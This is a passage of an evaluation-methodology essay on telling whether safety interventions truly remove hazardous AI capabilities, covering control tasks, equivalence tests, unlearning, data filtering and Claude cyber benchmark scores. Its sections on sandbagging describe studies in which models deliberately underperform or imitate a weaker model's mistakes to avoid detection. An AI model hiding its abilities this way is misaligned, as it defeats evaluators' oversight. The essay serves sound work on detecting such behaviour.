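Open answers raised the BBQ score by 5.8 points relative to the AI-facts score and by 14.0 points relative to the MMLU score. Before choosing between these estimates, an evaluator should check whether the two controls actually differ. The AI-facts set has only 10 questions, and the 95% interval for its change runs from −16 to +15 points. That interval includes the MMLU change of −9.2 points, so the difference between the controls could be due to chance. Given the same interval, the 5.8-point estimate could be anything from about −10 to +21, even before allowing for error in the BBQ score.

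The next step is to look for faults in each control. Three of the MMLU questions referred to answer options that the open version no longer showed. Removing those questions reduced the loss from 8.8 to 6.0 points when models answered directly. Guessing could explain another part of the loss. If models guess among four options whenever they don't know the answer, removing the options would lower their MMLU scores by about 5 points.

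The AI-facts questions have two possible answers, such as yes or no, so a model can still guess without seeing the options. It can also do this on BBQ, because the passages name the people the question is about. AI facts is the better control in that respect, but it is far too small. A larger set of harmless questions about short passages would probably be better than either.

Neither control can show whether the scoring was fair. A program marked the multiple-choice answers, and a language model judged the open ones. In an earlier post, *I Used Safety Benchmarks to Test Agentic Scaffolding*, Gringras argued that a lenient judge would have raised the control scores too. The revised paper no longer relies on this argument, because the judge had different instructions for each benchmark and could have been lenient on only some.

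The post also gave BBQ's multiple-choice score as 83.0%, which would make the two estimates 17.2 and 25.4 points. Correcting that score to 94.3% lowered both by about 11 points, more than the gap between the controls, so an error in the sensitive score can matter more than the choice of control.

### What preregistration revealed

Gringras published the main study's hypotheses, analysis plan and scoring rules before collecting the data. The paper lists the later changes, which include a different statistical model, a sixth AI model and a wrongly set limit on answer length. Gringras also fixed the design of the later format experiment before collecting its data, but labels that experiment exploratory.

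The plan included a placebo task, TruthfulQA, which asks questions that many people answer with a popular misconception. Gringras predicted that scaffolds would not affect scores on it. Scores rose by 0.9 points with ReAct and 4.1 with the multi-agent scaffold, and fell by 19.3 with map-reduce. Because the prediction was on record, Gringras couldn't reclassify TruthfulQA as a sensitive task after seeing the results without readers being able to tell.

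Gringras chose the AI-facts questions to measure sycophancy, then realised that they tested factual knowledge and used them as a control. In the main study, which used 500 of them, map-reduce lowered the average score by only 0.8 points, although 30.9% of the individual results switched between right and wrong. The scaffold therefore had a large effect on the answers, but changes in opposite directions almost cancelled out in the average. Evaluators should report how many control answers changed in each direction as well as the net change, and compare those counts with a retest of the untreated model.

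### Floors and ceilings

BBQ's multiple-choice score could rise by at most 5.7 points before reaching 100%. Limits like this can hide real changes or create false ones. Suppose a model scores 30% on a four-option hazardous test and 70% on a four-option control, and an intervention destroys all its knowledge. The scores fall by 5 and 45 points, to about 25% each. The difference-in-differences estimate is +40, which wrongly suggests that the intervention protected the hazardous knowledge.

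A ceiling causes the opposite problem, because a very easy control task can hide a large loss of ability. The parallel-trends test may miss either problem, because two sets that are both at a limit will always seem to change in parallel.

The evaluator needs easier questions if scores are near chance and harder ones if they are near 100%. If only the treated model scores at chance, testing it with a weaker dose of the treatment can show which ability disappears first.

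Limits also complicate comparisons between benchmarks. Gringras tested 23 combinations of model and benchmark, and the combinations with higher direct scores tended to lose more under map-reduce (a correlation of −0.41). High scores have more room to fall. Some are also high partly by luck, so it helps to measure the starting score and the change on separate halves of the questions.

### Why "no significant drop" is weak evidence

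A non-significant drop in score is not enough to show that a method has no side effects, because a noisy test can miss real damage. Xu and colleagues gave their models a 200-question test of general knowledge, with one answer per question. The untrained model's score ranged from 55.0% to 64.5% across three runs, so a real loss of several points could easily go unnoticed.

An equivalence test reverses the burden of proof. The evaluator starts by assuming that the change is large enough to matter and needs evidence to reject that. The usual version, called two one-sided tests, has five steps:

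1. **Set a margin.** Decide the smallest change that would matter, and write it down before testing the treated model.
2. **Calculate how many questions are needed**, using the formula below.
3. **Test both models on the same questions.** Find the average change and its standard error.
4. **Calculate the 90% interval**, which is the average change plus or minus 1.645 standard errors.
5. **Compare the interval with the margin.** If the whole interval lies inside it, the evaluator can reject a change that large in either direction. Each of the two tests has a 5% error rate, which is why the interval is 90% and not 95%.

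These invented results use a margin of 3 points. In each case, about 12% of answers change between right and wrong.

| Questions | Average change | 90% interval | Significant drop? | Within the margin? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | −4.0 | −9.7 to +1.7 | No | Not shown |
| 1,150 | −0.5 | −2.2 to +1.2 | No | Yes |
| 1,150 | −4.0 | −5.7 to −2.3 | Yes | Not shown |
| 10,000 | −1.0 | −1.6 to −0.4 | Yes | Yes |

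A paper would report both of the first two results as "no significant drop", but only the second supports a claim that the loss is small. In the last row, the drop is real but too small to matter by the evaluator's standard.

Evaluators should justify the margin they choose. Gringras chose 2 points as the smallest difference that could plausibly affect a decision to deploy a model. The importance of a given margin can depend on the starting score, since a 2-point fall from 98% doubles the error rate, while the same fall from 70% raises it by only a fifteenth. The margin should also be well below the targeted effect. In Anthropic's filtering study, the hazardous score fell by 2.9 points, so a 3-point margin would have allowed the control scores to fall just as far.

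### How many questions are enough

If the true change is zero, the number of questions needed for an 80% chance of passing is about

n = 8.6 × s² / m²

where m is the margin and s is the standard deviation of the change on each question, as in the earlier standard-error calculation. The 8.6 is (1.645 + 1.282)². The first number comes from the 5% error rate, and the second leaves a 10% chance of failing on each side.

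If 6% of answers go from right to wrong and 6% go from wrong to right, s² is 0.12. A 3-point margin then needs about 1,150 questions, a 2-point margin about 2,600 and a 1-point margin about 10,300. If the evaluator expects a true loss of 1 point, a 3-point margin needs about 1,900 questions, because the expected result is only 2 points from the margin. All these figures are higher if the questions come in related groups.

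A claim about several abilities needs a separate test for each, because gains and losses can cancel in an average. In Gringras's study, both ReAct and the multi-agent scaffold passed the overall equivalence test with a 2-point margin, but the results for individual benchmarks were less reassuring. One of these benchmarks, XSTest/OR-Bench, measures whether models refuse harmful requests and answer harmless ones.

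| Benchmark | ReAct | Multi-agent |
|---|---|---|
| BBQ | −0.21 (−0.72 to +0.31) | −7.55 (−8.58 to −6.48) |
| Sycophancy | +0.28 (−1.13 to +1.70) | +2.06 (+0.85 to +3.31) |
| TruthfulQA | +0.63 (−0.06 to +1.29) | +4.13 (+3.20 to +5.12) |
| XSTest/OR-Bench | −5.24 (−6.39 to −4.13) | −0.48 (−1.24 to +0.28) |

Only four of these eight results pass individually. The multi-agent scaffold's large loss on BBQ came from questions whose passages contained the answer, where accuracy fell from 84.9% to 67.9%. Gains on other benchmarks offset most of that loss in the average.

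### A safety loss that disappeared

Xu and colleagues also checked whether self-training made their model less likely to refuse harmful requests. In a test with 10 prompts, the refusal rate fell by 10 points, which agreed with earlier reports that self-training weakens safety. They then wrote a test with 50 prompts, sampled four answers to each prompt, and ran the test three times on the same saved models. One model had trained on its own solutions that matched the known answer, and the other on solutions that matched its majority answer.

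| Training data | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solutions with the known answer | −5.0 | −1.0 | −0.5 |
| Solutions with the majority answer | −1.5 | −11.5 | −0.5 |

Only the fall of 11.5 points was statistically significant, and neither of the other runs on the same model produced a fall nearly as large. A team that ran the test only once might have reported a serious loss of safety or none at all, depending on chance.

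The later runs had a standard error of about 4 points, so a true change had to be about 11 points, or 2.8 times the standard error, to have an 80% chance of being detected. Xu and colleagues therefore conclude only that any change is smaller than about 11 points. Even this conclusion is slightly too strong, because the 95% interval for the significant result extends to a fall of 19.6 points. They also identified refusals by searching for standard phrases near the start of each answer, so they would miss a shift to vaguer refusals.

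A standard error of 4 points with 50 prompts means that s² is about 0.08. By the same formula, showing that refusals had changed by less than 5 points would have taken about 275 prompts. More answers to the same 50 prompts would not have been a substitute.

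## Telling removed ability from hidden ability

Control tasks can't show whether a model has lost a dangerous ability or is only hiding it, because its scores on harmless tasks may stay the same either way. Paired requests can reveal a refusal but not a deliberately wrong answer, so the evaluator has to try to bring out the ability, a process called elicitation.

Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) demonstrated this problem in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*. They trained a small model on English and Korean text, and another of the same design on English alone. They then trained the bilingual model to copy the English-only model's predictions in both languages until their outputs were almost identical. Any test based on those outputs would have suggested that the bilingual model had never learned Korean. But when the team trained both models on Korean for 500 steps, the originally bilingual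 model learned it much faster. Better control tasks would not have revealed this difference, because the models' outputs also matched in English.

### Eliciting both models on both tasks

Elicitation can mean a better prompt, a few worked examples or further training. Any of these can also raise the score of a model that isn't hiding anything, so the evaluator should give the untreated model the same help and score both models on the control tasks too. The table continues the invented example and shows the per cent correct before and after elicitation.

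| | Hazardous biology | General biology |
|---|---|---|
| Untreated model | 60 → 63 | 70 → 72 |
| Treated model, if the ability is hidden | 42 → 57 | 64 → 66 |
| Treated model, if the ability is gone | 42 → 45 | 64 → 66 |

The recovered ability is the treated model's extra gain over the untreated model on the sensitive task, minus its extra gain on the control task. If the ability is hidden, the result is (15 − 3) − (2 − 2) = 12 points, which is the whole targeted effect when general biology is the control. The 6 points still missing are general damage. If the ability has been removed, the result is zero.

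Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, show why the untreated model matters. (Sandbagging is hiding ability in a test.) One team prepared five models, some of which underperformed on certain tests, and a second team tried to identify them. Training on one correct demonstration brought out the full ability of the underperforming models. It also raised the scores of some honest models, in two cases by 10 points, and the second team kept suspecting one of them.

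One model underperformed only on a set of hacking exercises. When its makers switched the underperformance off, its score rose by 13 points. Training on a demonstration raised the score by about 35 points, so much of that gain was probably ordinary improvement rather than hidden ability. Training the model on other tasks did not raise its hacking score, so a failed attempt at elicitation is weak evidence that a model lacks an ability unless the attempt used the sensitive task itself.

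### Deep Ignorance

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2026) applied this kind of test to data filtering. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens each, with and without text related to biological threats. The strong filter removed any document with two or more terms from a list of 6,178, which came to 8–9% of documents. The weak filter also used a classifier in the last stage of training to keep documents that contained the terms but looked harmless.

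The sensitive questions came from WMDP's biology section, where always choosing the longest answer scores 46%. To reduce such shortcuts, the team dropped 405 questions that three other models could all answer without seeing the question, leaving 868. They also used a "cloze" version of 1,076 questions, in which the model doesn't see the options and its answer is whichever of the four it assigns the highest probability. The general score averages MMLU, HellaSwag, PIQA (physical common sense) and LAMBADA (predicting the last word of a passage).

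| Score before further training | Unfiltered | Strong filter | Weak filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biothreat, multiple choice | 42.97% | 35.37% | 33.99% |
| Biothreat, cloze | 36.34% | 24.44% | 26.77% |
| General average | 56.05% | 55.53% | 57.88% |

Random guessing would score 25% on both biothreat tests. The strongly filtered model's margin above guessing was 58% of the unfiltered model's on multiple choice, but it did not score above guessing on the cloze test. Some multiple-choice questions may still be answerable through shortcuts, so that result could overstate what the filtered model knows.

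The filtered models might have done worse only because the filter had removed exam questions, leaving them less used to the format. To check, O'Brien and colleagues gave the unfiltered and weakly filtered models nearly 99,000 multiple-choice practice documents, after filtering out the biothreat terms. The biothreat score rose by 2.07 points for the unfiltered model and 1.96 for the filtered one, while their general averages rose by about 1.8 and 1.0 points. The filtered model's biothreat gain exceeded its general gain by about 0.7 points more than the unfiltered model's did. This recovered ability is too small to distinguish from zero with 868 questions, so unfamiliarity with the format doesn't explain the gap.

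The team then trained the models on scientific papers about the removed subject, for up to 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens. The filtered models remained resistant throughout, so the experiment gives only a minimum for how long the gap lasts. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that 10,000 steps isn't much, since anyone able to run 100 steps could probably run thousands. They expect good training data to be a greater obstacle, because the WMDP datasets and tests cost over $200,000 to make.

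Filtering removed knowledge from the models but not the ability to use that knowledge when the prompt supplied it. The filtered models did well on biothreat questions when the prompt included a passage with the answer. To find out what a model could do with a search tool, an evaluator has to test it with one.

### Unlearning applied after training

The same study compared filtering with circuit breaking, which trains a finished model so that hazardous text scrambles its activations. Circuit breaking did slightly better than filtering on the ordinary multiple-choice test, but further training on Wikipedia text quickly made it ineffective. The filtered models' biothreat scores didn't change under the same training.

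The Wikipedia result is better evidence of hidden knowledge than a recovery after training on hazardous papers would be. A model learns little about the answers from general encyclopedia text, so most of the recovered knowledge must already have been in the weights. *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?* (Doshi and Cooper Stickland, 2024) had found that training on unrelated data could almost completely restore performance after two other unlearning methods.

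But whether forgotten answers return depends on the choice of harmless training data. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) reports that training on examples in the same format about different people or things restored the answers, but training on examples about the same people or things in a different format did not. An evaluator who tries only one kind of text could therefore miss knowledge that another kind would restore.

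Retraining on the removed subject is a stronger form of elicitation, but it can teach the model the answers again, as *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* warns. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, avoid this by using facts that don't help anyone guess one another, such as the years of unrelated events. They make the model unlearn all the facts, retrain it on four-fifths of them, and test it on the rest. They also retrain the original model in the same way, and define

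recovery rate = unlearned model's accuracy after retraining / original model's accuracy after retraining

Every unlearning method that kept most of the model's other knowledge had a recovery rate of at least 88% for facts learned in pretraining. This figure doesn't correct for guessing. If the original model scored 60% on four-option questions, a model that had lost all of the knowledge would still have a recovery rate of 42% by guessing. A rate of 88% would mean keeping about 80% of the original model's score above chance, so most of the knowledge would still have survived.

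The results differed for invented birthdays that the team had taught the model by fine-tuning. For these, two of the three unlearning methods had recovery rates below 35%. Tests that teach a model made-up facts and then remove them may therefore overstate how thoroughly unlearning removes knowledge learned in pretraining.

### How fast a model learns what it never knew

Many abilities don't divide into independent facts. Learning to write one program helps with writing the next, so a model retrained on half of a programming course will improve on the other half even if it had lost the ability entirely. The evaluator can instead measure how quickly the model relearns, but Deeb and Roger point out that the number of training steps is hard to interpret without a reliable baseline.

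A suitable baseline is a model trained on everything except the removed subject, like Lee and colleagues' English-only model. If the treated model relearns the subject faster than the baseline learns it, some of the ability probably remained. The untreated model can't serve as the baseline because it already knows the subject.

Testing a model that was never exposed to the facts can also show whether models learn the answers from the test itself. Deeb and Roger took a model that had never seen their invented birthdays, trained it on some of them, and tested it on the others. Its best score was 31.2%, not far above the 25% expected from guessing, so learning some birthdays gave it little help with the rest.

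Training such a model takes a lot of compute. The survey *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) calls retraining without the unwanted data computationally infeasible for modern language models. Evaluators can instead use smaller models, a harmless substitute subject, or the filtered and unfiltered models that O'Brien and colleagues released.

A network with random weights is easier to obtain but less suitable as a comparison. *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models* (2026) compares how long a fine-tuned network takes to recover deleted grammar rules with how long the same network takes to learn them from random weights. The new network has to learn all the other rules too, so it could be slower even if the fine-tuned one had retained nothing of the deleted rules.

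The models' starting scores also affect the comparison. Suppose retraining raises one unlearned model from 30% to 55% and another from 45% to 58%. The first gains more but still ends with the lower score. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) deals with this by comparing versions of the models that had nearly the same score on the unlearned material before retraining.

An intervention might also make a model slow to learn anything, which would look like successful removal. Evaluators can check for this by teaching the model a new, harmless subject. *Not All Change Is Damage* (2026) trained three unlearned versions of a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on news articles and tracked how well they learned the new task and how much of the forgotten material returned. All three started at about 61% on the news task. The version with the paper's full method finished highest, at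 85.16%, and recovered almost none of the forgotten material, so slow learning can't explain its resistance to relearning that material.

### Scoring below chance

Forensic neuropsychologists test for faked memory loss by asking questions with a fixed set of answers, often only two. Someone who remembers nothing should get about half of the two-choice questions right by guessing. On 100 such questions, a guesser has less than a 1 in 500 chance of scoring 35 or lower, so a score that low suggests that the person knows the right answers and is avoiding them.

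A score near chance doesn't show ignorance, because someone who knows the answers can pretend to guess. Scores below chance are rare even among people who are faking, so clinicians combine several tests.

In *Below-Chance Blindness*, Cacioli (2026) tried this on three language models with between 3.8 and 8 billion parameters. Each model was told to underperform deliberately, then answered 500 ten-option questions in each of four subjects. None of the 12 scores was significantly below the 10% expected from guessing, and the lowest was 15.6%. Two models largely ignored the instruction. The third, Llama 3, mostly chose options E and F, regardless of their content. On physics questions where E was correct, its accuracy rose by 32.7 percentage points.

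The two models that ignored the instruction could avoid right answers when Cacioli asked for the least likely option, and their scores fell as low as 2.4%. Llama stayed above chance even when asked for the least likely option. The test can therefore fail because a model doesn't try to underperform, because it underperforms without looking for the right answer, or because it can't reliably avoid the answers it knows.

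The questions in that study always listed their options in the same order, which might have contributed to the pattern. In a follow-up, *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging* (2026), Cacioli rotated the options. Llama still chose E about half the time. It got 72.1% of questions right when the correct answer was at E and 4.3% when it was at A, compared with 38.0% overall when answering honestly. But it gave the same letter before and after rotation on only 37.3% of questions, below the 50% that Cacioli had set in advance as evidence of a fixed position rule, so its strong overall preference for certain letters didn't determine each answer.

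Evaluators can easily count how often a model chooses each letter, but a lopsided count doesn't prove that the model is hiding knowledge. Models often favour certain answer positions when they are unsure, so a model that has lost its hazardous knowledge might favour them on hazardous questions but not on the controls. Testing a model that was never exposed to that knowledge would show how much of this imbalance to expect from ignorance alone.

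A score below chance can also be misleading if the questions contain shortcuts. The longest answer is correct on 46% of WMDP's biology questions, so a model that always avoided the longest option and picked at random among the others would score about 18%, well below the 25% expected by chance, without knowing any biology. Evaluators should remove questions with shortcuts and rotate the options before using this test.

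Evaluators can also look at which questions a model gets wrong. Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, used a person-fit statistic, which flags a test-taker who fails easy questions while passing harder ones. They told models to be unusually cautious on only some harmful requests. At a threshold that flagged 10% of ordinary models, the statistic caught at least 80% of these cases. If a model changes its behaviour on every question, its pattern of answers can still look normal, so the evaluator needs an earlier score from the same model for comparison.

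That study tested refusals, so its detection rate may not apply to knowledge tests. A model could also avoid detection by making the mistakes that a weaker model would make. In a study by Taylor and colleagues, investigators missed a model that underperformed this way when they relied on its answers, and identified it only once they could train it.

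## Comparing whole models when the intervention cannot be isolated

Most of the methods described so far need two versions of one model, with and without the safety intervention. People outside an AI company rarely have both. They see successive releases, which usually differ in training data, default settings and safeguards as well as in the intervention.

Control tasks can still describe how two releases differ when the intervention cannot be isolated. If a new model gains 10 points on general coding and none on hacking, its hacking ability has fallen relative to its coding ability, whatever the reason, and that is useful to know when judging its risks. But difference-in-differences here measures the combined effect of everything that changed between the releases, so attributing the gap to one intervention requires further evidence.

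### Claude Opus 4.7 and its flat hacking score

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7 in April 2026 as the successor to Opus 4.6. In its announcement, Anthropic wrote that during training it had "experimented with efforts to differentially reduce" the model's cyber capabilities, but it did not say whether the experiments had worked.

The launch figures suggest that they had. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 makes a big leap in coding*, the score on SWE-bench Pro, a software engineering test, rose from 53.4% to 64.3%. The score on CyberGym, which tests whether a model can reproduce a known security flaw in real software from a short description, fell from 73.8% to 73.1%, according to *Two Red Bars. Read the chart end to end*, a blog post about Anthropic's launch chart. The difference-in-differences is −0.7 − 10.9 = −11.6 points.

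CyberGym has 1,507 tasks, so each score has a standard error of about 1.1 points, and a drop of 0.7 could easily be chance. The drop is therefore no evidence of a deliberate limit, although gentic.news called the flat score a policy choice and Kami Labs' *Claude Opus 4.7 Benchmarks* called the throttling "almost certainly intentional". CyberGym's failure to rise when coding scores did still needs an explanation.

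### The baseline moved

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the next model, Opus 4.8, confirms the 73.1% for Opus 4.7. The score for the older model, Opus 4.6, is less certain. Its own *System Card* (2026) gave 66.6% in February, and hugobowne's summary of the April card for Claude Mythos Preview still gives 0.67. Then gentic.news describes 73.8% as a "revised" score, and Zvi Mowshowitz's *Opus 4.7 Part 1* reports 74% from the Opus 4.7 card.

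The baseline seems to have risen by about 7 points around the time of the launch, probably because Anthropic changed how it ran the test. With the original baseline of 66.6%, Opus 4.7's CyberGym score of 73.1% is a rise of 6.5 points, and the difference-in-differences shrinks to −4.4. If Anthropic tested both models in the new way, the revised baseline is the right one and the difference-in-differences remains −11.6. Using the original baseline would then credit Opus 4.7 with gains that came from the change in the test.

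Published scores change for other reasons too. In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 4.6, Anthropic lowered a web-search score from 74.72% to 74.01% after improving its detection of cheating. That correction is as large as the fall on CyberGym.

Mythos Preview's scores provide a rough check on the estimate. If Opus 4.7 had gained as many points over Opus 4.6 on CyberGym as it did on SWE-bench Pro, it would have scored 84.7% on CyberGym. That is more than Mythos Preview's 83.1%, even though Mythos Preview was far ahead on coding. The assumption of parallel trends in percentage points is therefore doubtful here. A more cautious method is to compare the share of the gap between Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview that Opus 4.7 closed on each test.

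| Test | Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.7 | Mythos Preview | Distance covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Pro | 53.4% | 64.3% | 77.8% | 45% |
| Coding in a terminal | 65.4% | 69.4% | 82% | 24% |
| CyberGym, original baseline | 66.6% | 73.1% | 83.1% | 39% |
| CyberGym, revised baseline | 73.8% | 73.1% | 83.1% | −8% |

Measured from the original baseline, Opus 4.7 made about as much progress on CyberGym as on coding, so there is no shortfall to explain, but measured from the revised baseline it made no progress on CyberGym. If it had covered 24% to 45% of the distance, it would have scored about 76% to 78%, which is 3 to 5 points higher than its actual score.

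Even that range is uncertain. Mythos Preview's CyberGym score was about 83% both before and after the revision, so Anthropic may not have retested it under the revised method. Anthropic also describes Mythos Preview as a step change in cyber capability. If it is unusually good at hacking for its general ability, this comparison sets the expected score for Opus 4.7 too high.

### Is coding a fair control?

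SWE-bench Pro and CyberGym both require a model to navigate large codebases, which is a good reason to compare them. But Anthropic presents Opus 4.7 mainly as an improvement in advanced software engineering, and extra coding training could have produced the same gap without any reduction in cyber ability.

The estimate also depends heavily on which benchmark from the launch serves as the control.

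| Control | Change from Opus 4.6 | CyberGym minus control |
|---|---|---|
| CharXiv (reading charts) | +13.0 | −13.7 |
| SWE-bench Pro | +10.9 | −11.6 |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | +5.3 | −6.0 |
| Coding in a terminal | +4.0 | −4.7 |
| GPQA (science questions) | +2.9 | −3.6 |
| BrowseComp (searching the web) | −4.4 | +3.7 |

The average of the six estimates is −6.0, about half the headline figure. Some of these controls are poor. Opus 4.7 accepts images with more than three times as many pixels as earlier Claude models did, which probably explains much of the gain on charts. Kami Labs suspects that Anthropic also held back web search, though Anthropic did not announce that. If it did, BrowseComp isn't a control.

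Earlier releases can show how much changes in benchmark scores differ when nobody has announced a cyber reduction. Between Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, CyberGym rose by 15.6 points, from 51.0% to 66.6%. A test of financial research rose by 5.5 points, and MCP-Atlas, a test of using software tools, fell by 2.8. These changes differ from CyberGym's by 10.1 and 18.4 points, so a gap of 11.6 is not unusual in size, but its direction is unusual because CyberGym had been improving faster than the others and then stopped. Anthropic's SWE-bench results for Opus 4.6 covered Verified and Multilingual but not Pro, so that model's system card doesn't show whether CyberGym and SWE-bench Pro had moved together before.

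The MCP-Atlas result also depends on settings. Opus 4.6 scored 59.5% at maximum effort, which is a fall, and 62.7% at high effort, which is a slight rise. Opus 4.7 has a new tokenizer that can split the same text into up to 35% more tokens, and the model thinks for longer at higher effort levels. Either change could lower its score on a test with a fixed token limit without any loss of ability.

### Blocked requests and other hacking tests

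Opus 4.7 was the first model released with Anthropic's new cyber safeguards, which detect and block high-risk requests. It scored 73.1% with the safeguards off, so they did not cause the flat score. With them on, it scored 7.1%.

An outsider who tested both releases through the public service could have seen the score fall by more than 60 points and wrongly concluded that the training had removed the ability. The next release, Opus 4.8, scored 78.8% without safeguards and 1.0% with them, so it would have looked less capable than Opus 4.7 when it was more capable. Even with these external filters off, the model itself may refuse, so an evaluator would have to check the transcripts for refusals.

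Other hacking tests do not show a general reduction. Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 both scored 96% on Cybench, which is too close to the ceiling to be informative. Mowshowitz reports that on a test of turning Firefox browser crashes into working attacks, partial success rose from 22.8% for Opus 4.6 to 45.2% for Opus 4.7, and full success rose from 0.8% to 1.2%. The Opus 4.8 card lists Opus 4.7 at only 35.2% for partial success or better, but that is still a clear rise from Opus 4.6.

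These results don't rule out a reduction, since Opus 4.7 might have improved even more without one. The public figures are compatible with either no reduction or a reduction of a few points on the skills that CyberGym tests. To settle the question, Anthropic would have to publish scores for a version trained in the same way without the attempted reduction.

### The claim that hacking skill came from general progress

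Three months later, Anthropic made a different kind of claim about Claude Opus 5. The model's *System Card* (2026) states that Anthropic did not deliberately train it on cybersecurity tasks and that any skill it has at them "likely comes from general improvements in capability".

If general capability alone determined cyber scores, models of similar general ability should have similar scores. The card describes Opus 5 as comparable to Claude Mythos 5 on many evaluations, so the two are a natural pair to compare. These results all come from tests without safeguards.

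| Test | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-source software: found at least a crash | 38.5% | 79.4% | 80% |
| Open-source software: complete exploits | 0 | 4 | 13 |
| Firefox: at least partial success | 68.8% | 87.2% | 90.0% |
| Firefox: full exploit | 8.8% | 52.4% | 88.4% |
| Multi-stage attacks (CyScenarioBench) | 24.4% | 33.7% | 47.0% |

Opus 5 is almost as good as Mythos 5 at finding flaws but much worse at turning them into exploits. General capability doesn't explain that difference, at least as the other benchmarks measure it. In *Claude Opus 5*, Mowshowitz attributes the weakness partly to Anthropic avoiding relevant training. That would fit Anthropic's statement about where the model's existing skill came from.

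The result also depends on the kind of hacking. The UK AI Security Institute tested an early version of Opus 5 on simulated company networks and judged it about as capable as Mythos 5 and Mythos Preview at attacking small, weakly defended networks. The early version of Opus 5 completed one of the simulations in 8 of 10 attempts.

"General" training is hard to separate from "targeted" training in this area. A model that learns to fix memory errors in ordinary code also learns part of what it needs to exploit them. Three kinds of data would test the statement better than a comparison of finished models:

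- **Checkpoints.** Anthropic could score saved versions of Opus 5 on cyber and general tasks throughout training. If the statement is right, cyber scores should rise along with general ones, with no separate jump when the model trains on material related to security.
- **An ablation.** The company could train a smaller model with security-related exercises removed from its coding data. If its cyber scores fell much further than its other coding scores, the skill did not come from general progress alone.
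- **Many other models.** An evaluator could work out how cyber scores rise with general capability among models known to have had no special cyber training, then check whether Opus 5 scores what that relationship predicts.

Outsiders could attempt the third, though they would have to rely on developers' accounts of how they trained their models. They would also need a measure of general capability that doesn't depend on a single benchmark.

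### A general capability score

Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, built such a measure to find out whether safety benchmarks track anything other than capability. By "safetywashing" they mean presenting capability gains as progress on safety. Their method has four steps:

1. Collect many models' scores on a range of capability benchmarks. They used 12, including MMLU and GSM8K, with 26 chat models and, separately, 27 base models.
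2. Rescale each benchmark so that it has an average of 0 and a variance of 1 across the models.
3. Find the first principal component, which is the weighted combination of benchmarks along which the models differ most. Each model's value on it is its capability score. This one number captured 70.8% of the variation among the chat models.
4. Calculate the Spearman correlation between the capability scores and each safety benchmark, with higher always meaning safer. It is 100% if both put the models in the same order and −100% if the orders are opposite.

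About half of the safety benchmarks were strongly correlated with capability. For comparison, the capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 67.5%, and Ren and colleagues treated anything under 40% as low.

| Safety benchmark | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|
| QuALITY (long passages, used to study oversight of AI) | 88.8% |
| ETHICS (recognising moral considerations) | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA (avoiding common misconceptions) | 81.2% |
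| MT-Bench (quality of conversation) | 78.7% |
| CrowS-Pairs (stereotypes) | 28.5% |
| Resistance to human-written jailbreaks | −31.4% |
| MACHIAVELLI (ethical behaviour in text games) | −49.9% |
| Resistance to sycophancy | −66.8% |
| WMDP biology (lack of hazardous knowledge) | −87.5% |

A benchmark's name does not reliably show which group it belongs in. BBQ, the social bias test, has a correlation of −37.3% on questions whose passages leave the answer open and 76.8% on questions whose passages contain the answer. The second set mostly tests reading comprehension, but Ren and colleagues found that developers reported it as a measure of safety.

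"Safetywashing: Do AI Safety Benchmarks Actually Measure Safety Progress?" concludes that WMDP is not prone to safetywashing, because more capable models get worse safety scores on it. The strong negative correlation between capability and safety score also means that damage to a model's general capability can look like a safety improvement on this benchmark.

The weaker correlations are imprecise. With 26 models, a measured correlation of 33% is compatible with a true value from about −6% to 64%, and the real uncertainty is larger because several of the models came from the same families. The correlations can also change over time. Ren and colleagues suggest that some robustness tests measured something distinct from general performance in earlier models but no longer clearly do.

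*Safetywashing* notes that early research on robustness to corrupted data proposed metrics that control for capability. The paper itself reports correlations and does not adjust any model's safety score, but its capability score makes such an adjustment straightforward across language models. Suppose that, among models with no special safety training, a safety score rises by 3 points for each unit of capability. If a new release is 2 units more capable than the last and its safety score is 10 points higher, capability accounts for 6 of those points and the other 4 need another explanation.

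A single capability score can't show whether a model is unusually strong or weak at hacking. The research organisation Epoch AI has since built a separate index of hacking ability, the Cyber-ECI. Epoch AI found that nearly saturated benchmarks had hidden Mythos Preview's lead over GPT-5.5 at developing exploits, and that newer ones showed large gaps. Some of the earlier comparisons had also used a previous version of Mythos Preview, which was in fact close to GPT-5.5. Plotting a cyber index against a general one, with each model version labelled, would be a direct way to look for models like Opus 4.7 that might fall below the trend.

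### When capability is a cause of safety

Adjusting for capability can remove a real safety benefit. In the invented example, 6 of the 10 points came from the model being more capable, but the model may still be safer as a result if understanding instructions better leads it to make fewer dangerous mistakes. The adjustment can even hide part of a safety intervention's effect. Training a model to think through the consequences of its actions might make it both more capable and safer, and subtracting the capability gain would then remove some of the training's effect.

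Ren and colleagues accept that more capable systems are less likely to cause random accidents, but they give two reasons for setting such gains aside. A property that improves with scale will probably improve anyway as companies build larger models, so safety researchers should work on problems that scale won't solve. Greater capability also makes a model more useful to people who want to cause harm, so overall risk may not fall even if many safety scores rise.

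Both are good reasons not to call a larger model a safety advance, but they mainly concern which research deserves effort and credit. The adjusted score is for judging whether safety work added anything beyond general progress, and someone deciding whether to deploy a particular model still needs the unadjusted scores.

The simplest way to avoid the adjustment is to hold the model constant and change only the safety method. Vishnubhotla and colleagues later proposed comparing fine-tuned models at a fixed capability goal, with a similar aim. Ren and colleagues doubt that researchers will keep to such a rule once a benchmark becomes popular, and recommend benchmarks that control for capability by design.

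Their example is calibration, which is how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy. The Brier score, a common measure on which lower is better, can be split into two parts:

Brier score = squared calibration error + average of p(1 − p)

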